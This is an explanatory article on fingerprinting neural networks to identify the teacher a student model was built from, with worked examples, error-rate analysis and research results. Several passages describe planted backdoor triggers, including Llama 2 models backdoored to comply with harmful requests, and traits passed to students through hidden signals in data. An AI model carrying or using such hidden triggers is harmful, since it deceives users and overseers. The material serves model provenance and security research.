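# Tracing student networks to their teacher by inherited fingerprints

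## Teachers, students and the two ways a fingerprint is inherited

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable values called weights. Training a large network from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so developers often build a new network, the student, from an existing one, the teacher. Model fingerprinting is the attempt to work out which teacher a finished model came from. The party running the test, called the verifier, checks a suspect model for the teacher's fingerprint, a distinctive behaviour or statistical pattern that the teacher's students inherit and other models lack.

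A developer can build a student by copying the teacher's layers or by training on the teacher's outputs. The student inherits a fingerprint through a different mechanism in each case, and a fingerprint that survives copying often does not survive training on outputs.

### Copying layers

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how transfer learning usually works for image classifiers. The developer copies the early layers of a teacher, which turn an image into a list of features (numbers that represent edges, textures, shapes and so on), adds new classification layers on top, and trains the result on a dataset much smaller than the teacher's. The developer may freeze the copied layers, so that only the new ones change, or fine-tune them by continuing to train some or all of them on the new data. *Secure Transfer Learning*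 (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls the copied part the encoder and the new part the head, and says that training mainly updates the head and leaves the encoder frozen or nearly so.

Copying the teacher's layers gives the student every feature those layers compute, including features that the student's task never uses and that the student's maker has never looked at.

### Training on outputs

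Distillation copies no weights at all. The developer sends inputs to the teacher, records what comes back, and trains the student to reproduce it. The student can have a different size and a different architecture. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distinguish three forms by how much of the teacher the developer can see: training on the teacher's text, on its output probabilities, or on its internal features. With probabilities, the student's training usually minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the teacher,

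Σₓ Σ꜀ p_T(c|x) · log [ p_T(c|x) / p_S(c|x) ],

where p_T(c|x) and p_S(c|x) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer c on input x. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere. The important part for fingerprinting is the outer sum. It runs over the inputs the developer chose and over nothing else, so whatever the teacher does on other inputs has no direct influence on the student.

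### A toy example

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal, and secretly makes it answer "owl" whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner of a picture. It does this through a single feature h, which is 1 when the checkerboard is present and 0 otherwise. When h is 1, it adds 10 points to the score for "owl".

One developer copies every layer but the last, freezes them, and trains a new last layer to tell five dog breeds apart. No training photograph contains the checkerboard, so h is 0 on all of them. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in the last layer in proportion to the feature that weight multiplies, so the weights on h stay at their random starting values. The student still has the checkerboard detector, but it no longer leads to "owl", a class the student does not have. Adding the checkerboard to a picture still shifts the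 five scores, but the size and direction of the shift depend on chance. A careful owner can avoid this by training the teacher so that a picture with the checkerboard yields nearly the same features as some ordinary photograph of, say, a poodle. Any new last layer will then almost always give both pictures the same answer, since it receives almost the same numbers for both.

Another developer starts from random weights, sends the teacher 100,000 ordinary photographs, and trains a student on its answers. The feature h is 0 on all of these photographs, so a copy of the teacher without h would give exactly the same probabilities. Training on either teacher's answers from the same random weights would therefore produce the same student, so the student cannot have inherited anything about the checkerboard.

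This argument is slightly oversimplified. A real network does not confine its trigger to one feature, so planting the trigger also slightly changes its answers to ordinary pictures. The 100,000 photographs might also include a chessboard or a tiled floor. It is therefore safer to conclude that the student usually lacks the trigger.

### How the two routes compare in practice

Most of the measurements come from security research on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants to make a model misbehave. An owner would use the same mechanism to mark a model.

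*BadNets* (2017) gave an early demonstration of inheritance through copied layers. It started with a network for American traffic signs that misclassified signs carrying a small sticker. A user then kept the network's feature-extracting layers and retrained the top three on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A network built the same way from a teacher without this fault scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that had fired only for the sticker in the American network also fired for it in the Swedish one. As in the toy example, the student inherited a detector, and the sticker caused various wrong answers rather than one chosen answer.

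Later encoders carry a trigger that steers new heads to a chosen answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained a fresh head on clean data, one such trigger (from an attack called BadEncoder) still worked on 98% to 99.6% of images. Triggers planted by three other methods worked on only 7% to 58%, so inheritance through copied layers depends on how the owner planted the mark. The mark may also fade if the student's maker trains the copied layers further. In a test in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), fine-tuning a German traffic-sign network on Belgian signs slowly removed an ordinary trigger and removed a hand-built one after a single pass through the data. A third trigger, built into the network's architecture, still worked after many passes. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning can weaken or erase a trigger by overwriting the features behind it, but that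 researchers have also designed triggers that still work afterwards.

Fingerprints survive distillation far less well. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted a patch trigger in a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, then distilled the classifier on ordinary images. The trigger worked 99.11% of the time in the teacher but 0.11% of the time in the student, about the rate of random guessing. Three other kinds of trigger also worked less than 1% of the time in the student. They explain this the same way as the toy example, by the student never seeing an input containing the trigger.

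Results for language models look similar. De Muri and colleagues took six versions of Meta's Llama 2 with planted triggers that made them comply with harmful requests, and distilled each one into a student using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The triggers worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% of the time in the students. The trigger words were rare or absent in the Alpaca instructions.

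Zhang and colleagues distilled two kinds of marked encoder on clean images by matching their internal features, and the trigger's success rate mostly fell to between 0.2% and 13%. But in house-number classifiers the trigger still worked up to 58% of the time, which they attribute to the clutter in those photographs.

A more fundamental complication is that a teacher's outputs can carry traits that a person can't see in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prompted a language model to prefer owls, had it produce only sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those. The student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to more than 60%. They also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves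 the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. In their experiments, the effect appeared only between models with the same or a closely matched starting point.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that a shared start matters a great deal but isn't necessary. They measured the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. For Pythia, a family of small open models, the share was 97% when teacher and student were the same model and 19% when they differed in both starting weights and order of training data. Among those students, the median gain was 35 percentage points in the first case and under one point in the second. For OLMo, another model family, the shares were closer, at 86% and 37%.

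So the random start in the toy example contributed to the result. A student that begins from the same base model as its teacher is more likely to pick up traits that no one can see in its training data. But a trigger changes almost no outputs, unlike a broad preference, which shifts many of them slightly. De Muri and colleagues used Llama 2 models as both teachers and students, and the triggers still mostly failed to pass.

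### Natural and planted fingerprints

The trigger is a fingerprint the owner planted. Other fingerprints are natural, left by training without anyone intending them. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls natural fingerprints "intrinsic" and planted ones "invasive". A natural fingerprint might be a pair of very different images for which the teacher's layers happen to compute the same features. A verifier can use the pair to test whether a suspect model contains copied layers. A planted fingerprint can also be a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in all of a model's text that can be detected with a secret key. Natural fingerprints have the advantage of working for models already released, whereas an owner has to plant a mark in advance.

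Whatever its kind, a useful fingerprint has to meet four requirements.

- Students inherit it. Lee and colleagues call this persistence. In *From Construction to Injection* (2025) it is part of detectability: the marked model must still give the agreed response after someone has modified it.
- Unrelated models lack it, a property that goes by the name of reliability in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025).
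- A verifier can read it cheaply, ideally with a few hundred queries or less.
- It does not harm the quality of the teacher.

According to *EditMF* (2025), planted fingerprints are seldom both harmless and robust. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet teachers, the patch trigger that vanished in distillation lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points (76.5% against 76.7%). They also built marks from patterns that ordinary images already contain. These marks did carry over to distilled students, but they lowered the teachers' accuracy by 2.1 and 3.6 points.

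### What the verifier can see

The maker's access to the teacher limits what a student can inherit from it. Even if the student has inherited a fingerprint, the verifier can read it only with sufficient access to the suspect network.

A verifier's access to a suspect model ranges from open-weight to black-box. With open-weight access, the verifier has the suspect's weights, can inspect its internal features, and can compute its full output probabilities. This is the usual situation when someone publishes a model without crediting its source. With black-box access, the suspect sits behind a web service, and the verifier can only send inputs and look at outputs. These services differ in how much they return. Chen and colleagues distinguish services that return exact confidence values for each class, services that deliberately perturb those values but leave the top answer unchanged, and services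 that return only the top label. For a language model, the least informative output is text without probabilities.

In the toy example, a verifier with the dog-breed classifier's weights could directly observe h switching on. A verifier limited to labels would see an effect only if the checkerboard happened to change the predicted breed for a picture.

### Error rates, with a worked case

A fingerprint test produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as evidence. Suppose the owner of the ten-animal classifier pastes the checkerboard onto 20 images of random static, and a suspect model with the same ten classes classifies 7 of them as "owl". If a model with no link to the teacher labels each image "owl" independently with probability 0.1, it would label 7 or more as owls with probability 0.0024. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong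 if the suspect had no link to the fingerprint.

Suppose the owner flags any model that answers "owl" to 6 or more images. An unrelated model reaches 6 with probability 1.1%, which is the false-positive rate. If the trigger has faded in real students, so that they answer "owl" to each image 40% of the time, they reach 6 with probability 87%, which is the true-positive rate. Raising the threshold to 7 cuts the false-positive rate to 0.2% but catches only 75% of students. Because changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction, a true-positive rate means little unless it is reported with the false-positive rate.

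If the owner tests 1,000 models of which 10 are students, the six-owl rule flags about 9 students and 11 unrelated models, so most of the flags are wrong. For the same reason, a p-value of 0.0024 does not mean that the suspect has a 0.24% probability of being innocent. The one-in-ten assumption may also fail, because Chen and colleagues found that classifiers often put images of random noise into a single class. If every unrelated model did that, with the class chosen at random for each model, one in ten of them would answer "owl" all 20 times, and no threshold would bring the false-positive rate below 10%. The owner can check for this by measuring the rate on models known to be unrelated. When Chen and colleagues did so for their own test, it identified the right teacher for all 126 students of the teachers on its list, but wrongly named a teacher for 10 of 54 models that came from none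 of them.

In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) tested seven existing fingerprints on models that handle both images and text, with the false-positive rate held at 1%. The best fingerprint identified 86% of fine-tuned, compressed or merged copies, but none identified more than 2% of distilled students. A test they designed for distillation identified 33% of the students, with queries costing about 57 cents per suspect model.

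### Who wants to know

Owners have commercial reasons to trace students. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's public allegation that other developers had distilled its Claude models through paid access, and a dispute over whether Llama-3-V was an unacknowledged derivative of an open model, MiniCPM-V. An owner may also not want its model to end up inside a facial-recognition system or a weapon classifier, an example Chen and colleagues give. When a published teacher turns out to have a flaw, someone has to find the students that share it.

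The student's maker may have a legitimate reason to keep the teacher secret. Picking the right teacher takes considerable engineering effort, and Chen and colleagues consider the choice intellectual property that the maker is entitled to keep confidential, so they present their own test as an attack. Secrecy also helps protect the student. If the teacher is public, anyone who identifies it also has most of the student's weights and can use them to craft inputs that fool the student or to build a copy of it.

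## Identifying the teacher from copied layers

A student with frozen copied layers computes the same features as its teacher. A verifier who can download the teacher can therefore compute those features for any image, even though the student's new head is secret. The verifier can then design images that produce a distinctive response in students of one particular teacher, and this response serves as a natural fingerprint.

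### Driving the features to zero

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, considered students that keep all of a teacher's layers except the last and add one new layer. For an image x, such a student computes the class scores

S(x) = W · F_T(x) + b,

where F_T(x) is the list of features from the copied layers, W holds the new layer's weights, and b is its bias, a list of constants with one entry per class. A final step turns the scores into confidence values that add up to 1.

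Wang and colleagues used gradient descent on the pixels to find an image for which F_T(x) is almost zero. On that image the term containing W nearly disappears, so the student returns approximately b, whatever W it learned from its own data. An image designed for another teacher does not bring this student's features to zero, so W still affects the output.

The verifier doesn't know b, but Wang and colleagues expected its entries to be close in value, which would spread the student's confidence almost evenly over the classes. They measured the spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for wealth inequality. It is 0 when all classes receive equal confidence and 16/17, or 0.941, when one of 17 classes receives all of it.

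The experiments used seven students, each from a different teacher. Five of the students sorted flowers into 17 kinds, and the other two recognised people by their faces or irises. With the features set to zero by hand, the coefficient was below 0.011 for every student. On 100 ordinary test images, it ranged from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. A flower classifier that gives one class a probability of 1 also has a coefficient of 0.941.

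They then made ten fingerprint images for each teacher and sent them to every student. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the correct teacher and at least 0.443 for any other, so they proposed a cut-off of 0.1. The test also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3, which have the same architecture but different weights. It identified the correct teacher for students they built by following the public tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and PyTorch.

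The gap between 0.058 and 0.443 is wide, but the test has two requirements that a verifier often can't meet. The verifier must see the confidence values, because a service that returns only the top label would label the zero-feature image with whichever class has the largest bias. Every copied layer must also be unchanged. The coefficient never fell below 0.839, even with the right teacher's images, for a traffic-sign student with retrained later layers and a flower student with all its layers retrained.

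### Pairs of images with the same features

Chen and colleagues removed the need for confidence values. Instead of one unusual image, their test uses a pair: an ordinary photograph x and a synthetic image x′ that looks nothing like it but gives the teacher the same features. To make x′, the verifier solves

x′ = argmin over x̃ of ‖F_T(x̃) − F_T(x)‖₂, with every pixel of x̃ between 0 and 255.

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists of features. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and only the pixels change.

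The limit on pixel values is awkward for gradient descent, which can step outside the range. Chen and colleagues avoid this by writing each pixel as

x̃ = (255/2) · (tanh(w) + 1)

and searching over w instead. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x̃ always lies between 0 and 255 and w can take any value at all. They start with w = 0, which is a uniform mid-grey image, and run 30,000 steps of a standard gradient-descent method called Adam. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers introduces a small error, so they finally check that the teacher gives x and x′ the same top label, and start again if it does not.

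Now suppose that a student consists of the copied layers F_T followed by an unknown head C. Then

S(x′) = C(F_T(x′)) ≈ C(F_T(x)) = S(x).

The head will usually return the same label for both images, as with the checkerboard picture and the poodle in the toy example. The label itself does not matter. If a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" labels both a photograph of an aeroplane and its synthetic partner "cat", this still counts as a match.

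The verifier does all the optimisation on its own computer, without sending anything to the student. It can also reuse the same pairs on every other suspect model.

### Why other networks should disagree

The argument so far shows that students of the right teacher will match. The test also requires other networks to treat x and x′ differently, and whether they do is an empirical question.

Neuroscientists have produced some independent evidence for it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made images in nearly the same way, by adjusting white noise until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image. They did this for ten image classifiers and asked people to identify the images. People could recognise images matched at an early layer, but did little better than chance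 on images matched at the last layers. The network itself classified those images as well as the originals. Other networks also tended to misclassify the images that people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that it does not respond to some differences between images that affect other networks.

Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on depth. Pairs made from a teacher's early layers keep visible parts of the photograph, such as the outline of a plane, and many unrelated networks will respond to that outline. If the pairs were matched at the input itself, x′ would be a copy of x, and every classifier would match. The verifier therefore needs features from deep layers.

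The pairs may be less distinctive if the teacher was adversarially trained. Adversarial training uses deliberately perturbed images to teach a network to give the same answer despite small changes in the pixels. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that networks with different architectures come to share many invariances when trained this way. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), images matched at a late layer of an ordinary network were hard for other networks to recognise, while those from an adversarially trained ResNet50 remained easy. A pair made from an adversarially trained teacher might therefore also match on students of other teachers. Chen and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so their error rates do not cover this case.

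A verifier with open-weight access could skip the pairs and compare the teacher's and suspect's features directly on ordinary images. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares image encoders by how similarly they arrange the same set of pictures. Two encoders of the same kind scored as more similar than two of different kinds about 92% of the time, but the paper presents this as a way to find a model's family, not its exact parent. Separately trained networks can agree closely on ordinary pictures, which is why Chen and colleagues look for pictures where only one of them behaves in a given way.

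### From matches to a named teacher

For each candidate teacher, the verifier sends N pairs to the student and computes the matching proportion, the share of pairs for which both images receive the same label. It picks the candidate with the highest proportion, provided that this reaches a threshold

τ = max(1.5/c, 0.3),

where c is the number of classes. Otherwise it returns no answer.

The first term keeps the threshold above 1/c, the share of pairs on which a student that assigned labels uniformly at random would match. The term is 0.75 for a two-class student and 0.3 or less from five classes upwards, so the fixed value of 0.3 applies there. Chen and colleagues chose 0.3 by training students on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, hiding some of the true teachers from the candidate list, and looking for a value that caught most students with few false alarms.

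The 1/c figure is the most favourable case, because random agreement is more common when a student uses some labels more than others. A ten-class student that labelled 70% of unfamiliar images "8", regardless of what they showed, would match on at least 49% of pairs for any candidate.

Suppose the verifier has seven candidates and sends 50 pairs for each to a ten-class student. If VGG16's pairs match 31 times, VGG19's match 12 times and the rest match less often, the highest proportion of matches is 31/50 = 0.62 and the verifier names VGG16. If the best result were 12 matches, the proportion would be 0.24 and the verifier would not name a teacher.

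Each pair takes two queries, so the total is 2 × 50 × 7 = 700. A verifier that uses the same 50 photographs for every candidate needs the student's label for each photograph only once, so 400 queries would be enough, 50 for the photographs and 350 for the synthetic images.

### Results on 180 classifiers

Chen and colleagues used seven teachers trained on ImageNet: two versions of AlexNet from different providers, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. They froze each teacher's feature layers and built students for six tasks: telling dogs from cats, reading handwritten digits (MNIST), tagging faces with 40 attributes (CelebA), and sorting everyday photographs into classes (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10). With three heads for each pairing of teacher and task, this gave 7 × 6 × 3 = 126 students.

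They took the photographs for the pairs from VOC, a public collection that doesn't overlap with the training data of the teachers or the students. To see how much the choice of images matters, they repeated the test with handwritten digits, faces and random noise instead of the photographs. The test picked the right teacher for the following shares of the 126 students.

| Source of x | 1 pair per candidate | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
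|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC photographs | 40% | 84% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA faces | 45% | 81% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | 42% | 70% | 81% | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Random noise | 20% | 42% | 51% | 57% | 63% | 65% |

Guessing among seven candidates would be right 14% of the time. Noise does worst because students tend to put all of it into one class, and a match on that class is weak evidence about the features. Digits work well on students that read digits because those students spread the digits over many labels. For these students, 100 pairs were enough to identify every teacher.

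The number of classes in the student's task matters for the same reason. When Chen and colleagues sent VGG19's pairs to three CIFAR100 students built from VGG16, a close relative of VGG19, the matching proportions were only 0.13, 0.04 and 0.08. For three dogs-and-cats students also built from VGG16, they were 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86. VGG16 still scored higher, so the test identified the right teacher. But the threshold for two classes is 0.75, so if VGG16 had been missing from the list, VGG19 would have scored high enough for the test to name it as the teacher of two of the three dogs-and-cats students.

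The test does worst when the teacher is not among the candidates. Of the 54 models mentioned earlier that came from none of the candidates, 18 were students of GoogLeNet, and the test correctly returned no answer for 13 of them. The other 36 were classifiers trained from scratch, and it returned no answer for 31. The false-positive rates were therefore 28% for students of an absent teacher and 14% for models with no teacher. The samples are small, and GoogLeNet is the only absent teacher, but these rates are much too high to support an accusation. The same threshold produced few false alarms on the clothing pictures, which suggests that a verifier should calibrate it on tasks that resemble the suspect's.

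If the verifier doesn't know how many layers the student copied, it makes pairs for several depths and tests them from shallowest to deepest until the test no longer returns an answer. Chen and colleagues divided each teacher into blocks of layers and built students without the last block. The test identified the teacher of all 126 students. When they removed the last two blocks, it identified the teacher of 83. This fits the earlier observation about depth, because the remaining layers detect edges and textures that many networks detect in similar ways.

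### False matches and the supporting set

A student unrelated to the candidate can still produce a high matching proportion. In one case, AlexNet's pairs matched 86% of the time on a digit classifier built from VGG19, probably because neither photographs nor synthetic images resemble digits and the classifier put most of them into the same class. A classifier that labeled every image "1" would match on every pair for every candidate.

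To guard against this, Chen and colleagues find the most common label among the matched pairs, discard the pairs with that label, and call the rest the supporting set. If 86 of 100 pairs match, 82 of them on "8", the supporting set has only four pairs. A student with 60 matches, 45 of them on "7" and the rest on various digits, has a supporting set of 15 and provides better evidence despite its lower proportion of matches.

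They derive the required size from a null hypothesis in which the student is a "random classifier", one that divides up the space of images without regard to what they show. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be the probabilities of its labels. These add up to 1, so p₂ can be at most 1/2, and the same goes for every label after it. The probability that a synthetic image receives any particular label other than the most common one is then at most 1/2. For K matches on such labels the probability is at most (1/2)^K. This is no greater than a chosen significance level α when

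K ≥ log₂(1/α).

With α = 0.01 the right-hand side is 6.64, so the supporting set needs seven members. If it has fewer, the verifier sends more pairs until its query budget runs out.

For the 126 students, every answer that passed this check was correct. With 100 noise pairs per candidate, 44 of the 126 answers were wrong before the check, and only 41 answers passed it. The check also rejects many correct answers when there are few pairs. With ten VOC pairs per candidate, the test identified the right teacher for 120 students before the check, but only 32 answers passed.

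The derivation does not quite support the 1% figure, however. The bound (1/2)^K, which is under 1% when K is seven, is the probability that K particular pairs, chosen in advance, all match on the less common labels. But the verifier sends 100 pairs and counts whichever ones match. Consider a ten-class student that assigns each unfamiliar image to one of the same two classes at random, with equal probability. It would match on about 50 of the 100 pairs, well over the threshold of 0.3. About 22 of those would remain in the supporting set, where seven are enough. This student is a random classifier in the intended sense, and it would pass almost every time.

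A verifier could obtain a valid p-value without further queries by shuffling the answers it already has. It would randomly re-pair the labels of the photographs with the labels of the synthetic images many thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled pairs match at least as often as the real ones. A student that answers "8" to nearly everything matches just as often after shuffling, and so does the coin-tossing student, so neither would yield a small p-value.

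Even a valid rejection of this null hypothesis would not show descent. It would show only that the student responds to something x and x′ share. A student of this teacher does so, but so might a student of a similar teacher, or a competent classifier trained from scratch that picks up a leftover outline. Almost no deployed model is a random classifier, so ruling that out excludes very little. The relevant evidence is how the candidate compares with other teachers and with models known to be unrelated. The supporting set helps mainly by filtering out students whose answers are too uniform to be informative. Chen and colleagues report the results of the check only for the 126 real students, so it is unclear how many of the ten false alarms it would have stopped.

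They do offer one measure, eccentricity, that makes the comparison explicit. It is the gap between the highest and second-highest matching proportions, divided by the standard deviation of all the proportions. Eccentricity is low when several candidates match about equally well, as they would with the coin-tossing student.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, so its error rate has to be measured. They compared published fingerprints for image classifiers (Chen and colleagues' was not among them) with a simple baseline, which takes images that the teacher misclassifies and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the baseline did about as well as the more elaborate methods. On the transfer-learning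 part of the benchmark, the baseline and three other methods identified every student with 100 queries. Godinot and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy, because their unrelated models are too different from the teacher. The baseline can't replace the pairs, since comparing mistakes requires teacher and student to have the same classes. But the warning also applies to a list of seven candidates, since most of Chen and colleagues' teachers have quite different architectures. The hard cases will be those in which the real teacher is an unlisted relative of a candidate.

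### Candidates that are themselves behind a service

Some companies sell access to an encoder without publishing its weights. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* that the pairs can still be made by querying the candidate teacher. They estimate the gradient by moving the image slightly forwards and backwards along 100 random directions and recording how the features change, which takes 200 queries per step. With 100 steps per image and 50 synthetic images, each candidate takes a million queries, which they price at no more than $100.

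They applied this to 18 image classification services built from six encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, and identified the encoder in 16. In the other two cases the test gave no answer. When they removed the true encoder from the list for the six CIFAR-10 services, the test wrongly named another encoder once. They also correctly picked LLaVA-1.5's encoder from a list of seven. LLaVA-1.5 is a chatbot that accepts images but does not return class labels, so they asked it to rate how similar the two images in each pair were.

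Fu and colleagues' decision rule deserves some caution because a single match can satisfy it. They convert the matching proportions into z-scores, by subtracting the average over all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation, and name a candidate if only that candidate's score exceeds 1.7. With six candidates, a z-score calculated this way cannot exceed 5/√6, about 2.04, and it reaches that maximum whenever one candidate has any matches and the others have none. For a CLIP-based classifier of 101 kinds of food, CLIP's images matched once in 50 attempts and the other candidates' images never matched, so the test correctly named CLIP with the highest possible score. But a classifier that chose among 101 labels at random would produce at least one match in 50 attempts about 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would have returned no answer for this classifier and for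 four of the other five food classifiers.

### Fine-tuning and batch normalisation

Everything above assumes that the copied layers are frozen. The pairs are sensitive to changes in those layers because the two images have matching features only at the last of them. Feather and colleagues note that the activations in earlier layers generally differ, and the later layers make them match.

If the last copied layer only adds two numbers, a photograph that arrives there as 3 and 1 and a synthetic image that arrives as 1 and 3 both leave as 4, so a new head cannot separate them. If fine-tuning changes the layer's weights from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.9, the photograph leaves as 4.5 and the synthetic image as 3.9. In a real network, each fine-tuned layer disturbs thousands of such matches.

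Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last one to five blocks and found that the test generally became less accurate as more blocks changed. Eccentricity fell sharply for students of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, but much less for students of the AlexNet and VGG teachers.

They suggest that batch normalisation is responsible, since the three affected networks have it between their convolutional layers. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a running average from each feature and divides by a running standard deviation, both estimated from recent training images. When the student trains on new data, these estimates shift towards the new data. A feature that averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 1 on the teacher's photographs might average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 on handwritten digits. A raw value of 2 would then become 6 instead of 0, and every later layer would receive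 an input that the pair was not designed for.

How far the weights move seems to matter more than how many are free to move. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four or five blocks, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its previous value to keep training stable, and the test's accuracy sometimes went up again. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with an attack that forces errors by imitating the teacher's features for another image. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against a PyTorch student with frozen layers, and 87.4% of the time after they briefly fine-tuned all the layers at a low learning rate.

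How much this weakens the test in practice depends on how often developers fine-tune, and for many tasks they have good reason to. Chen and colleagues built CIFAR10 students from AlexNet that classified 62% of test images correctly with frozen layers and 87% after the last block was fine-tuned. On STL10, whose photographs are more like ImageNet's, DenseNet121 students gained nothing (97% frozen, 96% fine-tuned). Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap for traffic signs, where accuracy was 63% with all but the last layer frozen and 96% with the later layers retrained, but their face classifier did best with frozen layers. So the test is most reliable for students whose task resembles the teacher's, or whose makers had too little data to fine-tune. It scored perfectly on frozen CIFAR10 students, but a competent developer would have improved some of them before release.

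### Two ways to hide the teacher

A student's maker can also deliberately try to evade the test. Chen and colleagues tried two countermeasures on 21 CIFAR10 students, three for each teacher. Without countermeasures, the test identified the teacher of all 21 students, and their average accuracy was 77.5%.

A student's maker can try to evade the test by distorting every incoming image, a step that can be added to a finished student without retraining it. In the experiment, each image was cropped at random to 85% of its area and stretched back to full size. This destroys the fine pattern in a synthetic image but does fairly little damage to a photograph. The test then identified 13 of 21 teachers, and the students' accuracy fell to 72.3%.

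The verifier may still be able to respond by optimising x′ over many random crops. Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker facing a related defence, which deletes random pixels, can include the same random deletion while optimising the image. Chen and colleagues tested only one response, making the pairs from shallower layers, which lowered the number identified to 11 and then 10.

The other option, which Wang and colleagues devised, goes after the shared features directly. The maker retrains all the student's layers to classify well and, at the same time, to produce features far from the teacher's. In Chen and colleagues' version, the training minimises

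classification loss − λ · (distance between the student's and the teacher's features),

with λ = 10⁻⁶. The test then identified only 7 of 21 teachers, against the 3 that guessing would give, and pairs from shallower layers reduced this to 5.

With the defence, the students' average accuracy rose to 79.1%. Chen and colleagues note that retraining every layer also acts as fine-tuning, and their other results suggest that plain fine-tuning would have given much higher accuracy. Their CIFAR10 students with the last five blocks fine-tuned averaged 92.4%, about 13 points more than the defended students, although the two sets of training runs may differ in other ways.

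Wang and colleagues report that retraining lowered their face classifier's accuracy from 98.55% to 95.69% and raised their iris classifier's from 88.27% to 91.0%. Retraining the face classifier took two hours instead of several minutes. When they sent the true teacher's zero-feature images to the two retrained students, the Gini coefficient was above 0.98 for both.

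## Tracing fine-tuned language models to their base model

Developers usually adapt a language model by copying an entire existing network, the base model, and training it further. The base model is the teacher, and the fine-tuned copy is the student. The student has no new head and still uses the teacher's vocabulary, so a verifier can compare the two models' outputs directly instead of inferring shared features from matching labels. But fine-tuning often changes every layer, and the image-classifier tests did worst when every layer had changed.

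When a suspect model's weights are available, the obvious test is to compare them with the base model's. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, measured the average distance per layer between Llama 2 7B and 14 other models of the same size and architecture. Three unrelated models were 115 to 145 away. Ten of the eleven students were between 0.7 and 93 away, but Llemma, a student specialised in mathematics, was 189 away. They concluded that weight distance cannot settle ownership. This seems a little harsh, since a cut-off of 100 would have sorted 13 of the 14 correctly. The larger problem is that a verifier can't measure the distance when the suspect model is available only through a web service.

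### Planting secret pairs

Xu and colleagues instead trained the teacher to give a fixed response to ten secret prompts, called keys. Each key was a random-looking string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or arbitrary tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The response was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. They mixed each key and its response with five ordinary instructions so that the model would not answer every prompt with nonsense. Training a model with 13 billion weights on the resulting 60 examples took less than a minute on one GPU. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the keys and counts how often it gives the fixed response.

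How well the pairs survived fine-tuning depended on how the model had been trained on them. In the simplest version, the model learned to predict both the key and the response. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction or conversation data, ten of the eleven marked models gave only 32% to 44% of the responses. Xu and colleagues then put the keys into a dialogue and trained the model to predict only the response. All the responses then survived in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and 75% survived in the other. They suggest that a model trained to predict the whole key also learns its first few tokens, which appear in other text, so later training is more likely to overwrite what it learned.

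Another version achieved 100% throughout, but it requires the suspect's weights. The owner trains the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) together with a small extra module, and keeps the module private. To test a suspect, the owner puts the suspect's embeddings and the private module into the original network. The test doesn't use the suspect's other layers, so changes to them can't affect the result.

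### How many pairs a model can hold

A service can easily refuse prompts that look like random strings. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ordinary English sentences as keys, and a plausible but unusual continuation of each as the response.

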